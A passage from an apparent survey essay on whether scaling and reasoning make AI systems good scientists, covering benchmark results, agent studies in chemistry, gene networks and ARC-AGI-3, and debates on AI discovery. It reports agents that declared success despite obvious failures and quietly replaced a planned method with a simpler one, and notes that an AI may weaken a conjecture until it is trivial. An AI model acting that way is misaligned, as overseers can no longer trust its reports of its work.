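But the gains shrank. GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering, and raising it from medium to high had these effects:

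| Field | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70% | 69% |
| Chemistry | 53% | 60% |
| Materials | 74% | 75% |
| Physics | 58% | 60% |

Song and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning brings diminishing returns in scientific discovery. That is fair for three of the fields, but the seven-point gain in chemistry is not negligible. They also found that GPT-5 was only slightly better than its predecessor, o3, and clearly worse on eight of the 43 tasks. But extra compute still helped where models struggled most. GPT-5 Pro, which costs 12 times as much to run, answered nine of the 86 hardest questions that every other model got wrong.

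Taking a vote among several models would not have achieved this. The best models from four companies tended to do badly on the same tasks and often gave the same wrong answers, perhaps because they had trained on similar data. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer will almost certainly win a vote across 101 attempts. More attempts help when something outside the model, such as a proof checker or an experiment, can identify a correct one.

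The eight projects provided that kind of check. In one, models searched 1.37 million metal complexes for the one whose electrons an electric field displaces most easily. A calculation gave the result for each proposal, and three models found the best complex within 100 proposals. Yet all three did poorly on questions about the properties of such complexes. Song and colleagues think knowing which direction to search in mattered more than precise knowledge. By contrast, in chemical synthesis, models answered questions about single reactions well but often failed to put together a valid multistep route. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length, did best on that project.

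The eight projects are a small sample, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but tests them on different questions, so its scores cannot show whether the 2025 plateau has continued. It may not have, since scores on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026. Finding out would require testing current models on the 2025 questions, preferably at several size and effort settings.

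Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes a better-known claim about the limits of longer reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of disks. Just before that point, the models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had not reached their token limit.

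Critics replied that the test did not separate reasoning from writing out long lists. Moving *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and a model that knows the method may still run out of space or make a mistake. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study also had no solution. These objections weaken the claim that the models can't reason, but they do not explain why the models reduced their effort. If the cause was a quirk of training, as Bubeck believes, the failure does not show a limit on what more compute could do.

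### Where researchers stand

The strongest version of the case for scaling was popular before reasoning models existed. According to Fortune (2025), Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, said in May 2022 that "The Game is Over" and that what remained was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, replied in a New York Times article quoted by Mind Matters (2025) that scaling laws are generalisations from past trends, not laws of nature. The history of the 2022 formula supports him on this point. He also described language models as machines that regurgitate statistics, which is harder to reconcile with networks that learned procedures for sums they had never seen.

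Defenders of scaling often cite Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge in areas such as chess, Go and speech recognition. He did not mean that any method would work if made large enough. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised language models for imitating people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. His lesson therefore supports using more compute, but not necessarily on the networks that now receive most of it.

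Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is closer to the original view. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that models improve predictably at almost every mental skill researchers can measure as developers add compute and training tasks. His company sells such models, so he has an interest in the claim. The claim also covers more than scaling alone, since new training tasks bring new information about what counts as success. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as possible because it would be at least a key part of a generally intelligent system. He thought one or two further breakthroughs might also be necessary.

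Ilya Sutskever expects less from scale than he once did and now stresses new research, especially into why models generalise so much worse than people. Yoshua Bengio would keep very large networks but pair them with a separate model of the world. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little about the physical world, and wants systems to use video and other sensory data to learn what their actions would cause. All three expect future systems to use neural networks, so they disagree with Amodei about training and design rather than about whether such networks can reason.

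Most AI researchers seem to share these doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The first reasoning models were then about six months old, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether reinforcement learning counted as a "current approach".

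## How AI agents experiment and treat evidence

Records of what AI systems do are better evidence about scaling than researchers' opinions. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It might run a simulation, read the result and decide what to try next. The software that runs this loop, called a scaffold, can log each step, so researchers can check whether the agent tested its ideas and used the results, even when its final answer is right.

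### Ignored evidence in laboratory tasks

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks only required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required it to discover something hidden, such as which ions a solution contained, which molecule had produced a set of spectra, or how a network of resistors was connected. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-OSS-120b, or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with one of two simple scaffolds. The best agents scored almost perfectly on some of the known procedures, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and molecule tasks.

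The researchers also studied the agents' reasoning in about 620 runs. A language model labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement and so on. It then linked related steps, such as a result and the conclusion it informed. A result counted as ignored if it informed no later step, and a hypothesis counted as untested if it had no link to a test.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
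|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% |
| Left a hypothesis untested | 53% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| Revised a hypothesis after evidence against it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule and suspected it was an isopropyl ester. The spectrum it simulated for that compound had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, saying that simulations can have errors.

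That is plainly bad reasoning, but the overall percentages are harder to interpret. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* points out that the 68% is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. Longer runs give an agent more chances to do so. If it ignores 5% of its results, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of ignoring at least one in a run with 20 results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful of the three models and used its tools most often, yet it ignored evidence in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120b.

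Under the labelling rules, every tool output also counted as evidence, apparently even a message confirming that a file had been copied. This may be why agents ignored evidence more often when they followed known procedures (82% of runs) than when they had to test hypotheses (60%). The 26% figure for revision has a similar problem, since an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to revise it. A better measure would be how often agents changed their minds after a result contradicted them. The closest figure Ríos-García and colleagues report is that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each left a contradiction unresolved in about a quarter of their runs.

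### How reliable the labels are

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs, including its own. It was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about, and a missing link can make a result look ignored. It also read the logs in overlapping stretches of 20 messages, so it could have missed cases where an agent used a result much later.

Three experts checked the labelling model's labels on 25 runs. They accepted 95.7% of the labels and agreed with one another 92.6% of the time. Two reviewers who each accepted 96% of labels at random would agree about as often, 92% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.07 out of 1. Ríos-García and colleagues reply that kappa is misleading when nearly all the answers are the same, and a measure that adjusts for this came to 0.85. The experts accepted most labels but hardly agreed on which ones were wrong, so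 their check provides little information about the kinds of mistakes the labelling model made.

The study compares agents with ideals of good science, such as Popper's, rather than with chemists doing the same tasks. The students in Wason's experiments also left hypotheses untested and kept refuted ones, so people's records would probably show some of these faults too. The written record may differ from what a model computes, since researchers have found that many written reasoning steps have little effect on the answer.

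### Whether the model or the scaffold is at fault

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the faults mainly to the language models. They gave each model separate quizzes to estimate its knowledge and its reasoning ability in every field, and used the results to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained, the task and its difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the reasoning.

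The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The two scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent expressed its actions, so they could hardly have caused large differences in success. Neither had a way to summarise earlier work, look up old results or get a second agent to criticise the first. When a log grew too long for the model, the scaffold cut older messages, including tool results, to 100 characters, so the scaffold itself could make an agent lose evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure what agents achieve with minimal scaffolds, not what is possible with better ones.

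The researchers also tested how an agent takes over someone else's work by inserting steps from an earlier run into its history and letting it continue from there. For tasks with a known procedure, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve the results. When the agent had to identify ions or molecules, it needed nearly all the steps, which left it little to find out. When it was given nearly all the steps of a failed run, its success rate on these identification tasks fell to 12% or less. The agents apparently tended to continue whatever line of reasoning they inherited, even a bad one.

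### Repair without diagnosis

Judging whether an agent overlooked something important is easier if you know the right answer and which experiments could have revealed it. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, therefore built artificial gene networks. Each had 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits, all with invented names so that a model could not rely on memory. One hidden fault made at least one trait abnormal. The fault was either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that was always on.

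An agent could use up to 31 experiments to block a gene, raise or lower a gene's activity, or switch on a signal. It then had to name the fault before it could test a repair, so it couldn't find a repair by trial and error and base its diagnosis on it.

Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed 55% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also repaired all 20 and diagnosed 35%. GPT-5.1 repaired 40% and diagnosed 15%. All seven models were better at repair than at diagnosis. A simple program that blocked each gene once was also better at repair, fixing 70% of the networks and diagnosing 10%.

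For example, suppose gene A switches on gene B, which raises a trait, and the trait is too high because one of the two genes is stuck on. If blocking works even on a stuck gene, blocking B will lower the trait whichever gene is at fault. This repairs the problem but doesn't show which gene is stuck, so it is a useless test, like trying 6-8-10 in Wason's puzzle. Blocking A will distinguish the two cases, because the trait will fall if A is stuck and stay high if B is.

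Gogleva and colleagues first considered whether the agents had done too few experiments. Models that experimented more did tend to diagnose better, but a given model did not do better in the sessions where it experimented more. Models reached a correct diagnosis in 26% of sessions in which they ran more experiments than was usual for them, and in 29% of those in which they ran fewer.

The researchers knew how each network worked, so they could simulate every possible fault and every experiment. In 53 of the 60 networks, the available experiments could in principle identify the fault, so a lack of possible evidence was not the main problem either. The other seven networks each had at least two possible faults that no permitted experiment could distinguish.

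### How the agents chose experiments

In 43 networks, at least one experiment could separate the true fault from a rival. Agents chose such an experiment 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choices. The difference was small but consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

This comparison is somewhat harsh on the agents, because Gogleva and colleagues identified the discriminating experiments using the network's full wiring, which the agents did not know. An agent also has to use some early experiments to find out what the genes do before it has hypotheses to compare. Still, a good investigator should choose experiments less randomly as it learns more.

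In 91% of sessions, agents still ran at least one discriminating experiment before the diagnosis. This is close to chance: if each random experiment has a 19.2% chance of being discriminating, ten have a 1 − 0.808^10 = 88% chance of including at least one. Agents typically ran another 16 experiments afterward, so they usually had time to use the result, but only 30% of these sessions ended with the right diagnosis.

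The researchers illustrate this with an agent that suspected the gene G008. Three of its experiments gave results closer to what the true fault would produce, but 14 experiments later it still blamed G008. The appendix weakens this example. Before the agent's diagnosis, none of the experiments in which it changed a single gene or signal distinguished the suspected fault from the true one by the researchers' own standard. The agent ran an experiment that clearly refuted its diagnosis only after committing to it.

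Agents correctly diagnosed the faulty gene or signal 71% of the time when they tested it by pushing it both up and down, compared with 4% when they pushed it in only one direction. These figures don't show that teaching every agent to test both ways would help. An agent that already suspects the right gene or signal has more reason to test it thoroughly, so the suspicion could explain both the testing and the correct diagnosis.

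### Where the reasoning fails

Gogleva and colleagues tried to find which step the models were weak at by giving them records of real investigations and varying how much help they gave. Nearly all the records came from Claude Opus 4.6 sessions, and a typical record contained 22 experiments.

| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive experiment, two possible faults and the result each predicts | 97% to 100% |
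| A full record, two possible faults and the results each predicts | 88% to 100% |
| A full record and two possible faults, without predictions | 51% to 74% |
| A full record only | 37% to 77% |

When the models were told what results each fault would produce, they could identify the right fault, even if the decisive result was somewhere in a long record. In a variation of the first test, the researchers gave a model one fault as its current hypothesis and asked whether to keep or revise it. Most models chose correctly nearly every time. The large drop in accuracy came when the models had to work out the predictions themselves, and some then did hardly better than a coin toss.

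This result locates the failure more precisely than the logs of laboratory tasks could. The models could make the comparison in Bayes' rule once they had P(result if A) and P(result if B), but they often could not work out those probabilities. Their weak point on the checklist of scientific abilities was therefore deriving predictions. A model that can't do this will also have trouble choosing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses.

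The models also often failed to recognise uninformative results. On 43 questions where the two predictions differed by less than the measurement noise, they called the result uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the result. So the models sometimes revised their conclusions too readily, as well as sometimes not readily enough.

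One reason for caution about the main finding is that the models had to answer the questions about full records within 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Comparing two faults across 22 experiments and three traits could require 132 predictions, although a few would be enough if the model chose the right ones. A reasoning model with a much higher token limit might do better.

Qwen 3.5 was right 53% of the time when choosing between two faults, but 77% of the time when it had to name the fault from scratch. If deriving predictions were the only obstacle, the two-option task should have been easier. With only 43 records, chance may explain part of the gap. Qwen's 77% shows that most records contained enough information for a model to find the fault without knowing the wiring. There is no human score for comparison.

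### Learning the rules of an unknown game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests experimentation with simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal by playing. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. The number of actions counts because a player that tries everything will eventually solve some levels without learning much. ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by people who completed it.

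The best model at the benchmark's release scored 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's own paper on it. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of conditions, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. It also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the benchmark's word for the scaffold:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
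| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The difference comes mostly from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its past moves and short notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI found that changes of this kind raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

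Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises this comparison because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over 7.8% and is the right score for judging progress between models. But ARC Prize measured the 99.9% itself, and that score is arguably more relevant for judging what Astra can learn about an unfamiliar game, since a person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

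These results also show that a scaffold can matter a lot. With good memory and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. Extra reasoning helped greatly on the standard harness, where the model repeatedly had to work out what was going on, but made almost no difference when the model could remember. This is evidence against the idea that scaffolds barely affect an agent's reasoning, although the effect may differ between games and chemistry.

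With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called this "effectively reaching human parity". The baseline testers were ordinary members of the public, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people, even in games the models solved, but it found that a model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it works out the rules.

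Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand and used these notes to plan several moves ahead, which suggests that it does more than try actions until something works. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs to model a maze with guards and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The models in the gene experiment were bad at deriving and checking predictions. Writing a hypothesis as a program may help, since the computer then works out the consequences.

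The games in ARC-AGI-3 are still far simpler than research. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite solution. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent, and notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Attempts at whole research projects

Research projects are more open-ended because nobody tells the agent when it has succeeded. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents attempt four machine learning projects, from the first idea to a finished paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and two Claude models from 2025 wrote the code and most of the text.

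Three of the four projects failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two existing methods for planning in simulated worlds. When training proved slow, it replaced the combination with a simpler, standard method. Even if the code then ran, it no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. They also report that agents declared success despite obvious failures.

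The fourth project produced a paper showing that one way of detecting attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules does not work well. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Acceptance there is weaker evidence than it would be at an ordinary conference. People also helped by stopping most of the failed experiments and toning down claims in the paper that were too optimistic.

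*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The agents had up to six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and money for computing. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would grade a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

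The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the agents' two papers were poor, and the reviewers scored them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started well, with hypotheses similar to those of the human authors, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Abandoning hypotheses this quickly is the opposite of the stubbornness in the chemistry tasks, but both come from misjudging what a result shows.

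Bayes' rule shows why it is a mistake to give up a hypothesis because a small experiment found nothing. Suppose the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and the experiment would detect the effect 30% of the time if it exists and give a false positive 5% of the time if it doesn't. Finding nothing lowers the probability of the hypothesis only to (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 42%. If a larger experiment with the same false positive rate could detect the effect 95% of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability to 5%, and giving up the hypothesis would make sense.

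Each agent could ask another copy of the model to review its draft. In about fifteen rounds, these AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections the human experts later made, such as that the data were hand-picked. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than running a better study. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could be used as a signal for reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

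Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work. They had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. These biases could have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but they probably don't explain why reviewers complained, for example, that the conclusions didn't follow from the experiments. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results.

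### Whether newer models make the same mistakes

Some of these faults are less common in newer models. Ríos-García and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of its runs, while GPT-4o, which is about a year older, did so in 21%. These figures come from an appendix table. The text beside it gives 4% and 1%, but only the table is consistent with the overall rate of 26%. The newer model did not ignore evidence less often, though its longer runs make that comparison unfair.

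In the gene experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed 55% of the networks and GPT-4o diagnosed 7.5%. But when both models read the same records and had to choose between two faults without being given the predictions, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 65%. That difference may be chance, but the newer model showed no advantage at the step where Gogleva and colleagues locate the failure. Much of its lead when the models ran their own experiments seems to come from collecting better evidence. On the same networks, GPT-4o scored 9% when it ran its own experiments and 37% when it instead read a full record, nearly always from Opus 4.6.

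AI agents' engineering seems to have improved faster than their judgement in whole research projects. The 2025 models that Trehan and Chopra used often failed to build what they had planned, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed all the engineering and fell short mainly in deciding what the results meant and what to do next. The tasks differed, so this comparison is rough. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, they saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the failures came from one company's model or one badly designed scaffold.

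None of these studies of how agents reason included GPT-6 Astra. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest it can form and test hypotheses when the rules are fixed and the game soon shows whether a plan has worked. Researchers could give it the gene networks, with enough room to reason and the ability to run code. If it still repaired networks much more often than it diagnosed them, its skill at unfamiliar games would not have carried over to finding causes.

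## Whether AI systems can make discoveries and invent theories

An agent can test its ideas carefully and still find only what people already know. A discovery may be the solution to a problem someone else has stated, a fact nobody knew, or a change in the concepts scientists use to state their problems, as when Einstein treated gravity as the curvature of spacetime.

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They list examples by AI for the first two, such as predicted protein structures and a formula for the concentration of dark matter. For new frameworks, they list human examples, including calculus and field theory, but put only a question mark for AI.

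### Solving problems that people have stated

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with neighbours one unit apart has 180 such pairs. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum could not grow much faster than *n*. More exactly, for any positive number ε, however small, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* was large enough.

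An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that the model built a family of counterexamples using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI helped verify the construction. Mossel's objection still applies, since outsiders can't search the model's training data for an earlier version. But this was one of the best-known open problems in its field, so a published solution would probably have been noticed before long.

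In February 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth described a smaller case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 solved a combinatorics problem that he had been working on for several weeks. Jeannot reports that the model needed a few hours and about thirty rounds of exploration.

OpenAI claimed far more in October, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model alongside a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so they remain claims until mathematicians check them. A proof that passes the Lean check establishes only the statement as written in Lean, so people still have to confirm that the statement matches the original problem and judge whether it was worth proving.

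Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program such as Lean can check each attempted proof. Laboratory science has no such checker. If one hypothesis in a thousand is true, and an experiment detects every true one but also supports 5% of the false ones, then testing a thousand hypotheses would support one true one and about 50 false ones. A system rewarded for each supported hypothesis would get 98% of its rewards for false ones. Repeating the experiment would filter these out, but each repetition takes time and materials.

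Simulations are quicker, but a bad test can reward an empty theory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from the study of complicated systems. Researchers often want to describe such a system with fewer variables, and one common test is whether the variables' current values can be used to predict their future ones. A description whose only variable is always zero passes perfectly, because zero always follows zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems while containing no information about how any of them behaved. Somebody had to think of a second test, which checked whether the description preserved certain measurable quantities, and the description failed it every time. Mathematics has a similar problem, since an AI system that can't prove a conjecture may weaken it until it is trivially true.

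These results are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. But when people had stated the problem beforehand, they had also decided what would count as a solution. Zhang points out that even the most independent AI systems so far have worked inside a framework that people set up.

### Finding new facts

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Shalyt and colleagues call it AI's most prominent success in science to date and say it reached an accuracy that decades of human effort had not. Jeannot considers it an advanced instrument rather than an independent scientist, because people chose the problem, designed the network and set its training goal.

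AlphaFold also needed the protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out by experiment and putting in a shared database. Researchers agreed on what made a predicted structure right or wrong. Few fields have both a collection like this and a question that researchers can answer with it, which helps explain why there are few similar successes. More compute will not supply the missing data. If nobody has measured how a group of molecules behaves in living cells, a network has to extrapolate from other molecules, and someone has to measure the behavior to check the prediction.

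Shalyt and colleagues worry that AI is moving away from theory. Physics progressed from predicting patterns to laws such as Kepler's, and then to theories built on principles. AI started with programs such as BACON and Eureqa, which searched data for explicit equations, but its most visible successes are now networks that predict proteins or the weather without such equations. They argue that a theory can run into a crisis, whereas a network that only predicts can just be retrained. They attribute the shift to developers' choices, not to the nature of neural networks. Researchers can also extract a rule from a trained network, as Nanda and colleagues did when they found trigonometry in one that added numbers. Nobody has yet shown that this can reveal an unknown law in a network as large as AlphaFold.

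When a language model works with researchers, it can be hard to tell who made a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026).

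Both statements can be true, since Anthropic said "helped". How much credit Claude deserves depends on what was left to find when it received the group's results. Its part was small if the results already contained the explanation, but if they contained puzzling measurements and Claude proposed what the enzymes do, it supplied the hypothesis, which is a large part of a discovery. A full transcript would help to settle this, as would an experiment that gave the measurements, without the group's interpretation, to both the model and biochemists who did not know the answer. Whether the enzyme system exists and works as described is a separate question for the laboratory.

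### The argument that language models can't jump

Changing the concepts is the hardest of the three, and Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks it is beyond language models. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, takes his title from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist jumps from experience to axioms, deduces what follows from them and compares the results with experience again. Zahavy's argument runs roughly as follows:

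1. General relativity rests on new axioms, above all the equivalence principle, which says that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.
2. Induction could not have supplied them, because the data gave almost no reason to give up Newton's theory.
3. Deduction could not have supplied them either, because it only works out what follows from axioms.
4. Einstein reached them by abduction, and he did this by imagining what an observer would feel.
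5. Language models can do induction and deduction, but they have no experience of the physical world to imagine with.

Conclusion: language models cannot invent a theory like general relativity.

Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all seem to fall equally fast whatever they are made of. From inside, the physicist can't tell this apart from standing still on Earth. Zahavy argues that Einstein had no words for the idea at first and relied on his memory of how gravity feels.

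The claim about the data is mostly right. The only known exception to Newton's theory was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun shifted by 43 seconds of arc more per century than the theory predicted. Mercury travels about 538 million seconds of arc around the Sun in a century, so the discrepancy was about one part in 12.5 million. A network trained to reduce its average error would have gained almost nothing by removing it. But astronomers had measured the orbit precisely enough to know the discrepancy was real, and a learner that compared its errors with the uncertainty of the measurements would have noticed it too. The data didn't show whether to add a planet or replace the theory. They were more useful later, for checking Einstein's work. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein knew in 1915 that his draft theory got Mercury's orbit wrong, and was thrilled that November when his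 new equations got it right.

Zahavy concedes that AI could do much of the deduction. He thinks that an AI could notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and that a modern language model given Einstein's 1915 assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law in weak gravity. Zahavy suggests that a system could find such errors by trying different subsets of the axioms.

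That suggestion weakens his argument. A system that can try different subsets of known axioms can also try new ones, and it can write down an axiom without deducing it. A language model, for example, can produce the sentence "gravity and acceleration are the same thing" by recombining familiar words. It is harder to pick that sentence out from thousands of worthless ones, because that requires working out its consequences and comparing them with what people know.

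It is also not entirely clear which kind of abduction Zahavy means. He writes that the ARC puzzles, on which o3 did so well, require an abductive leap because they give too few examples for induction and no instructions for deduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he accepts that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations. On this reading, he denies only that they can invent a cause for which language has no template yet. That claim is easier to defend, but it depends entirely on the idea that such inventions need a body or something like one.

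### Whether a jump needs a body

Many conceptual changes in physics did not start from an imagined physical experience like Einstein's elevator. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* looks at eight occasions when physicists introduced new concepts into the Standard Model, the theory of elementary particles. In four of them, physicists introduced the concept to keep the theory consistent, and experimental evidence came later. For example, they proposed the charm quark so that certain unwanted reactions would cancel out in the calculations, and experimenters later found it. If language models are best at formal reasoning, these cases suggest a way for them to reach new concepts without sensory experience. However, the paper adds that no discovery system its authors know of contains a formal theory in which it could prove theorems about consistency.

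Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, answers Zahavy with an example in which a model received a figure from research on the lasting traces that gravitational waves leave. The model proposed that the central mathematical structure in the figure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer calls such an inference "identity abduction". It counts only if the prompt did not contain the match, the model specifies exactly what corresponds to what, the match has a checkable consequence, and the check comes after the proposal. He grants that people with bodies created the diagrams but argues that using them does not require a body.

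One real case would be enough to refute the claim that abduction always needs a body. Farmer says his case does not show a general ability, and he proposes a benchmark with decoys and blind tests to look for one. His example is also fairly different from Einstein's, because both structures already existed and the model had to identify them as the same. But the equivalence principle is somewhat similar, since physicists had long known that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on.

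*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites another reply, from Zheng-Xin. Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and treating gravity as the effect of a massless particle. So Einstein's elevator thought experiment was not the only way to general relativity. But quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, and Feynman knew what he was looking for. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) mentions another reply by Gangloff, who doubts that the jump is a single ability and wants benchmarks to test its mechanisms separately.

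### Whether mistakes have to be costly

Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that language models lack something, but they think it is a cost for being wrong. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges radiation energy only in fixed amounts, *E* = *h*ν, where ν is the frequency and *h* a constant. They argue as follows:

1. Classical physics implied that a hot body would radiate infinite energy at high frequencies.
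2. Induction did not lead to Planck's proposal, because a formula without it already fitted the data.
3. Deduction from classical physics produced the infinity, so it could not remove it.
4. Planck imagined no bodily experience. He changed the theory because an infinite error was too costly to keep.
5. A system can therefore invent a new axiom only if an error becomes physically more expensive the larger it is.
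6. A language model with fixed weights uses no more energy for a wrong answer than for a right one.

Conclusion: language models lack what Planck had, however large they are.

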